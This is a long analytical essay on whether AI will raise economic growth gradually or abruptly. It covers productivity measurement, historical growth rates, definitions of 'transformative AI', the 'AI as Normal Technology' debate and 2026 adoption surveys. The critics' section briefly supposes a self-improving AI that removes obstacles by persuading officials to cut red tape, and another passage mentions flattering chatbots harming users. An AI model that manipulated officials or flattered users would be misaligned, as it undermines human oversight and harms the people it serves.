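Suppose firms make $2 of unrecorded investment for every dollar of recorded AI investment, which equals 1% of output. If AI investment is growing by 40% a year and the stock of AI capital by 25%, official TFP growth is 0.3 percentage points too low (2 × 1% × 15%). If investment growth later slows to 10% while the stock is still growing by 20%, official TFP growth is 0.2 points too high. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same rate.

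In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether AI could explain why American growth had been 0.55 percentage points lower in 2010–17 than in 2000–07. The gap came to $107 billion a year, while companies' recorded AI investment was between $26 billion and $39 billion. AI could account for the gap in 2017 only if each recorded dollar of AI investment came with $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment. They thought this plausible, because earlier research had found that stock markets valued a dollar of computers at up to about $12. But they said AI investment before 2017 had been too small to explain much of the slowdown in those years.

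### Could the J-curve be wrong?

One objection to the J-curve is that it fits any result, because its supporters can take rising productivity as a sign that AI is working and falling productivity as a sign that firms are investing in it. David and Wright made a similar point about comparing computers to electric motors. They thought the history could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a productivity surge had to follow.

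Estimates for older technologies lend the complaint some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that true TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, mostly because of unrecorded investment in software. The official figures were still falling behind even though software was decades old. This is consistent with the theory if firms kept increasing their investment, but someone told in 2004 to wait for the upturn would still have been waiting 13 years later.

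Still, the theory makes predictions that could fail. The measurement error depends on investment growing faster than the capital stock, which can't go on forever. When AI spending levels off, measured productivity growth should rise above true growth for some years. If measured productivity stays flat instead, the unrecorded investment was probably worth little.

Stock prices offer another test, since investors should value firms that have built a lot of useful know-how at more than their recorded assets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this gap to estimate the unrecorded investment in the first place, which assumes that market prices are right. In a bubble the test would fail, because overexcited investors would make worthless reorganisation look like valuable capital.

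Comparing firms avoids some of this trouble. Firms that adopt AI should do worse than similar firms at first and better later. Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Erik Brynjolfsson report causal evidence of this pattern, as quoted in IP Carrier (2026). But firms can also gain by taking customers from rivals, without any gain to the economy as a whole.

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson said that the "harvest phase" of the AI J-curve had begun (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). If measured productivity growth falls back over the next few years without another leap in AI investment, he will have been wrong, or at least early.

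### The 2% trend

American income per person rose about twentyfold in 150 years. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, describes in *AI and Economic Growth* (2025) how it never strayed far from a trend of 2% growth a year, whatever people invented. Even the 1920s surge in manufacturing hardly moved it off that trend.

One explanation Jones offers is that ideas are getting harder to find. Each great technology eventually reaches diminishing returns, and the economy needs another to keep growing at the old rate. If so, AI could be the next such technology, and growth would stay near 2% or recover to it.

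Some of the evidence fits the pattern of delayed gains. Productivity growth has been slow since 2007, so AI has a slump to make up. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, found that American productivity growth tended to be lower during the eras of electrification and information technology than at other times. Baily and colleagues add that earlier forms of AI and other digital technology are part of the recent trend, and their contribution may be fading. Generative AI would have to match their past contribution just to keep growth from falling.

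AI could still have a large effect merely by keeping growth on trend. If growth would have slowed to 1% a year without AI, 25 years at 2% would leave the economy 28% larger than it would have been. But nobody can observe the economy without AI, so people would see ordinary growth and might reasonably conclude that AI had done very little. Likewise, the graph can't show what growth would have been without electricity.

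The alternative is that the trend is no guide to AI's effects, because AI can itself invent. In Jones's theory of growth, income per person depends on how many ideas people have ever had, because any number of people can use the same idea, while only one person at a time can use a given computer. Ideas come from researchers, so for income to keep growing in the long run, the number of researchers has to keep growing, which ultimately depends on population. Electricity and computers made researchers more productive but couldn't do research themselves. If AI can, the number of researchers could grow as fast as companies can build chips.

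Machines have been taking over parts of research all along, which weakens this argument. Jones writes, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), that many of the great inventions automated some of the work of finding new ideas, yet long-run growth didn't change. Baily and colleagues call such tools "inventions in the method of invention" and think generative AI is probably one, since it helps researchers to observe, analyse, communicate and organise their work. But microscopes and the printing press are in the same category, and growth stayed at 2% or lower while they were in use.

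So a lot depends on whether AI takes over part of research or nearly all of it. The 2% record is good evidence about tools that leave people an essential part of the job, but very weak evidence about a technology that leaves them none. AI has come closest to doing the whole job in mathematics, where researchers need no laboratory and can check proofs by computer, but most of the research that raises incomes involves building things and testing them.

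Jones calls it pessimistic to expect the 2% growth trend to continue, and admits that spending his career studying the graph of that trend biases him towards that view. He still expects AI to change the economy profoundly over about 25 years. In his slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he compares the internet's effect between 1990 and 2020 with AI's between 2015 and 2045, and expects AI's to be much larger.

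## What "transformative" and "discontinuous" mean

Jones expects AI to outdo the internet, and Kapoor and colleagues call it transformative, but neither description indicates how large the change would be. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave the strictest well-known definition of "transformative". He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

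According to Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, most people who encountered this definition thought it meant something smaller. He partly blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a change about as large as those that electricity and computers brought. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the first Industrial Revolution was far larger than any other on the chart, including those from the Black Death and the two world wars.

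"Comparable to" leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition itself. The second test measures only what AI is able to do, so AI could pass it before any company had reorganised around it.

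*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, also defined the term by share of work, as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. But Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024) that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. That took two centuries, and people moved into new kinds of work. A test based on the share of work therefore needs a starting date and a deadline. Karnofsky gave a starting date, 2016, but no deadline, and half of that year's jobs could well disappear by 2100 too gradually for anyone to notice a revolution.

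*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) prefers a graded scale. It calls a change transformative if no motivated group could reverse it in practice. AI is "narrowly transformative" if it changes one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. It is "transformative" if it changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and "radically transformative" if it also shifts the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be transformative and expect very different futures, since this definition of "transformative AI" includes a technology on the scale of electricity, which Karnofsky's was meant to exclude.

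Economists have tried to define "transformative" in numbers. In 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, published a book edited by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal. Contributors had to assume the existence of a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The editors' introduction describes this as millions of systems that match or beat the brightest people at virtually all mental work, each running 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The assumption covered what the systems could do, and the contributors had to work out the effects.

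The editors' own research agenda instead defines transformative AI by its effects, as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity (TFP) to at least three to five times the historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. If the average is about 1% a year, the threshold is 3% to 5%. In the standard growth model, firms add machinery as output rises, so output per worker eventually grows about one and a half times as fast as TFP, or 4.5% to 7.5% a year. These rates are far above modern American growth but nowhere near explosive.

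Statisticians can check whether this definition has been met, but it leaves out changes that don't raise output. If AI surveillance allowed a dictatorship to last indefinitely, that could count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition but would not meet the productivity threshold.

### Three senses of discontinuity

A discontinuity can be a break in the growth rate, where output starts growing much faster and keeps doing so. Statisticians can detect this only after some years.

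A discontinuity can also be a change that comes faster than people and institutions can adapt. If an occupation shrinks by half over forty years, most of the loss can come from retirements and young people choosing other careers. If it shrinks by half in five years, many workers lose their jobs in mid-career. Total output could grow at the same rate in both cases. Korinek warns of this kind of discontinuity when he says that AI may give societies only a few years to adjust.

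The most radical possibility is that labour would no longer limit output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines transformative AI as AI that lets capital replace labour well enough for capital to drive growth on its own. At present, a bakery with one baker gains little from a tenth oven. A country can build more ovens but not more bakers, so growth depends on making each worker more productive. If machines could do the baker's work too, a country could expand output just by building more machines.

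### Britain's slow revolution

The Industrial Revolution is the usual example of a transformation, but Britain's economy grew slowly for decades, and more slowly than historians once thought. Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, found that industrial output in the decades around 1800 grew about a third more slowly than earlier estimates. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, puts total factor productivity (TFP) growth at 0.19% a year between 1801 and 1830, compared with 1.3% in estimates from forty years earlier. The new machines transformed cotton and iron, but these were a small part of the economy. Steam power added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to TFP growth between 1760 and 1830.

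The break in growth did come eventually. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, estimate that output per person grew by 0.27% a year from 1707 to 1822 and by 1.03% a year from 1822 to 1913. Income doubles in about 260 years at the first rate and in 68 at the second. Crafts and Mills chose 1822 by eye, guided by historians' accounts, so the exact year means little, but the acceleration is well outside the margin of error. Still, an economist in 1820 with perfect statistics would have seen sixty years of famous inventions and hardly any growth.

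Some people did experience a sudden break. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes the hand-loom weavers of Manchester, many of whom survived mechanisation by working 18-hour days for collapsing wages. Most other occupations changed over generations.

The limits on output changed more deeply. Before coal, Britain had to get most of its fuel, fibre and animal power from a fixed amount of land. Coal loosened that limit. Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention rather than fast productivity growth in the short run. This supports the idea that AI could be transformative long before it shows up in GDP. It also means that if a discontinuity has to happen within years, the Industrial Revolution wasn't one for Britain as a whole.

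### Fast growth without a new kind of economy

China's output grew by more than 9% a year on average for about four decades after 1978, fast enough to double roughly every eight years. Hundreds of millions of people left farming within a generation, so China had a break in growth and, for many families, an upheaval. But the factories, power stations and management methods already existed elsewhere, and China could copy or buy them. Its growth slowed as it got closer to the richest countries. Britain had a smaller version of this after the Second World War. According to Crafts, its output grew by 3.36% a year from 1950 to 1973, far faster than at any time during the Industrial Revolution, but it remained the same kind of economy.

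China evidently built roads, cities and power grids fast enough to grow at 9%, so it's hard to argue that no society could absorb such growth. But China could import ideas from the United States and other countries at the technological frontier. For those countries to grow at 9%, AI or something else would have to supply new ideas.

The surge in American productivity growth in the late 1990s is the weakest case. Growth only doubled, and only for about a decade, which falls short of the NBER editors' threshold. People coped, and labour remained as necessary as before.

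The Black Death shows how much can change without a lasting break in growth. It killed nearly half of England's population around 1350. Crafts and Mills find that output per person was about 40% higher afterwards, because fewer people shared the land and equipment. Yet the trend growth rate was 0.03% a year both before and after.

### Doubling times

A growth rate is easier to grasp as the time an economy takes to double. At 2% a year, output grows about sevenfold in a century, so the table also shows how long each faster rate would take to produce the same growth.

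| Output doubles in about | Growth per year | A century of 2% growth takes | Position it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 2% | 100 years | Platform shift or less |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 58 years | General-purpose technology with unusually large gains |
| 13 years | 5.4% | 38 years | Transformative but paced by institutions |
| 5 years | 15.4% | 14 years | Comparable to the Industrial Revolution within a decade or two |
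| Under 3 years | 30% | Under 8 years | Explosive growth |

The matches are loose because people who hold these positions rarely commit to a growth rate. A general-purpose technology could also keep growth at 2% rather than raise it, as electricity seems to have done. Growth of 5.4% would fall within the range implied by the NBER editors' threshold and would fit a century's worth of change into one working life.

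*Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (Rinehart, 2024) reports that the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu define explosive growth as at least 30% a year, roughly ten times the historical rate. Rinehart thinks AI could "revolutionize our world" well short of that, and that even doubling productivity would be groundbreaking. But productivity already doubles about every 35 years, so the claim is incomplete without a time frame. He also quotes the economist Matt Clancy's calculation that ten years of 20% growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress, enough to go "from covered wagons to rocket ships". Clancy doubts that economists' models would still work for growth so far outside experience.

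Published forecasts cover almost the whole table. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the spread to disagreement about AGI, which AI researchers generally expect and most economists don't. The low forecasts are based only on what recent models can do. So a forecast of modest growth often depends on an undefended assumption about technology.

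### Has growth sped up before?

The usual reply to people who have only known 2% growth and find 15% absurd is that 2% would have sounded absurd to a medieval farmer. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2000 that the world economy has passed through distinct growth modes, doubling roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years or so once they farmed, and about every 15 years after industry spread. If another mode followed and sped growth up by a similar factor, the economy would double in weeks or even days.

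David Roodman reached a related conclusion for Open Philanthropy in 2020 by fitting a single curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, allowing growth to depend on the size of the economy. In the best fit, growth sped up as the economy expanded, and output reached infinity around 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than it looks, not as a literal prediction.

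Trammell and Korinek argue more modestly that constant growth looks like a recent anomaly when viewed over a long enough period, and that nothing rules out another acceleration.

The data for most of this history are poor. Nobody recorded the output of the ancient world, so researchers combine rough population figures with guesses about income. Estimates are disputed even for England, which has unusually good medieval records. By one set of estimates, output per person grew an average of 0.2% a year from 1270 to 1770, nearly tripling. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years earlier. Using the more optimistic estimates, Crafts and Mills find that growth rose to 0.84% a year in the late seventeenth century and then fell to 0.27% for over a hundred years, which is hard to reconcile with one smoothly accelerating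 curve.

Hanson's version is compatible with an uneven path because it requires only a few large jumps. But it rests on just two, the start of farming and the start of industry. These can show that a third is possible, but they are very weak evidence of when it would come or how large it would be.

Growth since 1900 is the strongest evidence against a continuing acceleration. Growth in the leading countries has been roughly constant despite a century of automation, which is why Aghion, Jones and Jones ask how AI can be reconciled with steady growth. The world economy has grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the two decades before.

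The best reply builds on Jones's theory that growth depends on the number of people looking for ideas. For most of history, a larger economy could feed more people, and their ideas made it larger still. This loop broke when families began having fewer children as they grew richer, from the late nineteenth century in much of Europe. AI that could do research would restore it, because extra output could again pay for more researchers. The long-run record, including Hanson's doubling times, therefore adds some support to the case for explosive growth, but only if AI can stand in for people almost completely.

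### From ability to output

AI's abilities can jump without a jump in output. An AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis would show a leap in ability but add almost nothing to GDP, because hardly anybody buys proofs. Even a jump in a valuable skill affects the economy gradually, because firms adopt it at different times. Suppose every firm doubles its output when it adopts AI, and firms accounting for a twentieth of the economy adopt it each year. The economy would gain an average of only about 3.5% a year over the twenty years, on top of its normal growth. If adoption took forty years, as it did for electric motors in factories, the gain would be under 2% a year. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, finds the same staggered pattern in earlier general-purpose technologies, though he thinks AI that replaced human labour in most domains would bring unusually profound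 change.

Firms may also have little use for extra intelligence at first. In the NBER book, a chapter by Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb models AI as "genius on demand". It is mainly useful for solving unusual problems, but managers have designed most work so that nobody needs to solve them. Firms therefore underuse the AI until they redesign the work.

In the same book the economist Benjamin Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the speed of innovation even if intelligence is unlimited. Suppose a new battery takes four years of thinking and design and six years of building and testing. If AI does the thinking a hundred times faster, the total falls from ten years to just over six, which makes the project about 1.7 times as fast. But better thinking could also reduce the amount of testing. If AI's simulations replaced two thirds of the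 building and testing, the battery would take about two years, so the speedup depends heavily on how much experimentation AI can replace.

Economic output can also break from its trend without any jump in technical ability. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine that does all human work can be built at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. Companies would then start replacing workers in large numbers with a machine that engineers might have known how to build for decades.

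## The argument that institutions set the pace

Whether firms take five years or forty to adopt AI could matter as much for growth as what AI can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, is still the best-known case against a sudden break.

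Narayanan and Kapoor start from the idea that AI affects people only once somebody uses it. Before then, researchers have to invent a method, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations have to change the way they work. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. So Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades even if the models improve quickly. The table follows a talk that Narayanan gave on the essay at a World Bank conference.

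| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same popular ideas |
| Products | Code editors with AI built in | Models can do a task before they can do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Firms, laws and social norms have to change |

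### What "normal" means

The title "AI as Normal Technology" misled many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that we should think about AI as we do other powerful technologies, such as electricity, rather than as a separate species with plans of its own. They intend this as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice to treat AI as a tool that people can and should control.

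Calling AI a "normal technology" doesn't imply that it is dull or that its effects are predictable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title than "AI as Normal Technology" in an ideal world. It also points to social effects that surprised most observers, such as the harm that flattering chatbots do to some users' mental health.

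They also don't mean that AI progress will stall. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor thought these new supporters had misunderstood them, because the essay's forecast of slow effects never depended on weak models. They added that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view.

This makes the view hard to test by watching what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that many causal steps separate a more capable model from its effects on society, which they call almost tautological. But those steps could still happen quickly, so to forecast decades they also need evidence about how long each step takes. They take that evidence mainly from safety and from the history of other technologies.

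### The sepsis model

One of their examples is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, built it to score each patient's risk. When University of Michigan researchers tested it on patients at their own hospital, it missed 67% of those who developed sepsis and set off alerts for thousands who didn't, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

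The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model as 63%. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who wouldn't, the model would score the first higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the problem was that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals.

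Epic replied that the researchers hadn't adjusted the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. But a later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), found that the model did no better than chance when given only data from before patients received treatments or tests. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

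Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that a model can do well in its developer's tests and badly in a hospital, and that people are therefore right to be slow with AI where mistakes could cause serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction for decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still relied on decades-old methods.

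The sepsis case shows why hospitals should be careful with AI, but it is an awkward example of slow adoption. Michigan's hospital was already using the model when the researchers began their study, before anyone had published an independent test.

### Rebuilding organisations

Adaptation is the slowest stage, as it was when factories took about 40 years to reorganise around the electric motor. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan said that adaptation had barely begun even in programming, where AI agents caught on early. Even before agents, writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. Engineers also have to find out what customers want, and then test, install and take responsibility for the software. He speculates that software firms might eventually become unnecessary because other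 companies could make their own programs, but that would mean reorganising a whole industry.

Differences between countries support the idea that organisations matter. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found large gaps in AI adoption between the United States and Europe, and within Europe. Some of the difference comes from the kinds of workers and firms each country has, but adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI. Workers in these countries can mostly get the same models, so differences in the technology can't explain much of the gap.

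Some organisations hardly change at all. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are now obvious.

### Potential and bottlenecks

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues started a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), and explained its outlook with a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis is how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis is how seriously they take the obstacles between AI's abilities and its effects.

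In Kapoor and colleagues' diagram, people at the top left believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. People at the bottom right treat today's professions, rules and organisations as fixed and try to limit AI to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues think this can go too far, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They place themselves at the top right, with people who take both AI's potential and the obstacles seriously.

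The change since 2025 is smaller than the word "transformative" suggests, since the original essay already described electricity that way. The tone on policy has changed more. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that keeping AI under control wouldn't take drastic intervention. The founders of STABL say that adapting to AI will require dramatic institutional change. The claims are compatible, because a society could keep control of AI and still need to rebuild its courts and universities. But someone who read only the first claim might have concluded that little needed to be done.

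The chart treats AI's potential and the obstacles as separate questions. Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's critics would disagree. They accept that obstacles exist today but expect a sufficiently capable AI to remove them.

Kapoor and colleagues develop this argument in most detail for medicine. Narayanan says the clinical trials that delay new drugs often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents companies from doing more of the testing by computer simulation, and how regulators could work differently.

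However, a fixed delay postpones change without making it gradual. Suppose trials take ten years and AI finds a hundred good drugs in 2028. Patients would get none of them until 2038, and then all hundred at once. Medicine would improve gradually only if something limited how many trials could run at the same time, such as a shortage of patients and doctors willing to take part.

AI might also make trials more productive by picking better candidates. If the share of drugs entering trials that win approval rose from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. The trials example is therefore a strong argument against sudden cures in the next few years, but a weaker one against rapid change in medicine later.

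### Tasks a computer can check

The widening gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between checkable and open-ended tasks likely comes from how models are trained. A computer can tell whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid, so AI companies can train models on millions of attempts and reward the successes. Nobody has an equally easy way to score a business strategy.

The same difference distorts benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically, so they can overstate or understate what AI does in practice. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about Narayanan and Kapoor's view, argues that the parts of professional work that are easiest to measure tend to be the least representative. Kapoor's group instead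 gives agents long, messy jobs, such as building an app and getting it into Apple's App Store, or doing open-ended AI research, which agents have so far failed to do.

The line between checkable and open-ended work is less clear than the argument requires. Narayanan called creativity the epitome of an unverifiable task, and said in July 2026 that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, apart from a few exceptions in narrow fields. By November AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can check that proof, but finding it presumably took creativity. So AI may be able to do creative work wherever somebody can check the final result, which includes much of engineering as well as mathematics.

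### What the critics say

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called "AI 2027" in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In it, AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at virtually everything. Scott Alexander and other members of the group answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, but that the boldest will set the pace.

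A hospital that buys a sepsis model has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT what is missing from a treatment plan without anyone's permission. Alexander and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They think AI spread this way because it is enough like a person that a lawyer can consult it as they would a paralegal, without reorganizing the firm.

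Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI is different from relying on it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but many uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys differ so much that they must measure different things, and neither shows how often doctors change a treatment because of AI's advice.

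Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that ChatGPT's early growth, to 100 million users in about two months, came from curious people trying it out. A year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. That argument has not held up well, since ChatGPT now has more than 900 million weekly users. Their evidence about how deeply people use AI was stronger. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on a given day.

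Another objection is that AI can do much of the work of installing AI, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. AI agents can already move old software to new systems cheaply, as Claude has done. Outdated software is one of the main obstacles to change in large organisations, and cheap migration would remove it.

Narayanan replies that agents aren't reliable enough to do this unattended. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, which a company could safely give it. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task, so someone would have to check all its work. His team measured how consistent agents were, how well they handled small changes, whether they detected their own failures, and how much damage those failures did. Over roughly two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

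Reliability is an odd basis for an argument about institutions, however, because AI companies can improve it in the laboratory. Better models will not settle questions such as who is responsible when an agent deletes a customer's records, or whether the law lets AI give legal advice. If companies are holding back because AI is unreliable, adoption could speed up abruptly after a few good model releases.

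Software also spreads faster than machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now release a new AI ability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, whereas people had to wait years for PCs and internet connections to become affordable. They think this has made the whole process only slightly faster, because people still take time to change their habits and organisations take longer.

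Competition should shorten that time, since a firm that cuts its costs with AI can take customers from firms that don't. The effect is strongest in industries with many rivals and few rules. Air traffic control has no competitors, and a hospital rarely loses patients because its paperwork is slow. Companies that reorganise early may also look worse than their rivals for a few years, as the productivity J-curve predicts. Competition can also waste the gains. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of law, where AI makes it easier to file lawsuits and so creates more work for both sides.

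The most damaging objection, if it's right, is that the average firm doesn't matter. Alexander and colleagues' scenario depends mainly on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The laboratories are lightly regulated, good at using AI and already use their own models. If they automate their research, they could produce an AI able to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

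Narayanan and Kapoor respond that an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But in a footnote to their guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Narayanan repeated the condition in Seoul, defending the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity happens. That is a large exception, because much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether one will happen.

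### Common ground

The two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. They agreed that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that it would remain a normal technology until somebody built strong AGI, which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if anybody built and deployed such a system within ten years, things would not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view would have failed or stopped being useful.

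The two sides' forecasts are the clearest test either has offered. "AI 2027" forecast that strong AGI was more likely than not within the decade, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think AI can reach that level only by learning from use in the real world, which limits the pace.

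Some of what they agreed on already looks too cautious. They expected that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently, and that it couldn't work by itself for long periods until strong AGI arrived. By late 2026, AI had produced major new mathematics, and agents were finishing long software tasks by themselves. These mistakes were about AI's abilities, so they don't refute the claim that institutions set the pace, but they suggest that the statement's other forecasts for 2029 deserve less confidence.

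### How widely people used AI in 2026

Survey estimates of AI adoption range from a fifth to more than three quarters. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares three of these surveys for the Federal Reserve. The Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior executives in November 2025 whether their firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey is a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults, weighted to match the population.

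| Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms of all sizes (Census Bureau) | Firms using AI in any business function | 17–20%, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | Jobs at firms that use AI | 32%, winter of 2025–26 |
| Senior executives (Atlanta Fed) | Jobs at firms that use AI | 78%, November 2025 |
| Adults aged 18 to 64 (Real-Time Population Survey) | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41%, November 2025 |

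The range in the first row comes from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the employment-weighted figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by the bureau's researchers. Much of the gap between the surveys comes from firm size. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms but provide 56% of jobs, and they use AI most. In August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using AI, according to Poleg's chart of the Census data.

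The wording of the question matters almost as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". When it began asking about use in any business function, the share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose by 7.5 percentage points, from under 5% to about 12%. Allen also suspects that executives feel some pressure to say that their firms use AI, which may push up the Atlanta figure. So the Census figure is the best guide to how many businesses use AI, and the population survey is the best guide to how many workers do.

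For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used the population survey to ask workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which involved generative AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it. But no task had an adoption rate above 70%, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reports that at least half of workers used AI on fewer than 3% of tasks. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

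Some of these findings support Narayanan and Kapoor. Office clerks use AI less than its technical abilities would predict, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules, while people with more freedom at work use it more than predicted. But people doing nearly identical work differ widely in how much they use AI, which rules alone can't explain. Workers who learn to use AI for one task tend to use it for others, so use should grow as people gain experience.

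Use of AI at work is deepening, though not very fast. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. The share of all working hours spent using it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share that people estimated they saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. If weekly users work 40 hours, they use AI for an average of about six and a half hours a week and save a little over two.

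On these figures, working hours spent with AI have been growing by about 28% a year. If that rate continued, they would reach half of all working hours around 2035, which is slower than "AI 2027" implies but faster than factories electrified. Growth could slow well before then, or speed up as agents improve.

AI has spread quickly compared with earlier technologies of the same age. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) measured adoption from each technology's first mass-market product and found that generative AI had spread about as fast as the PC at work, and faster than the PC or the internet overall. By 2025, 54.6% of American adults under 65 used it, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). About 20% had used PCs after three years.

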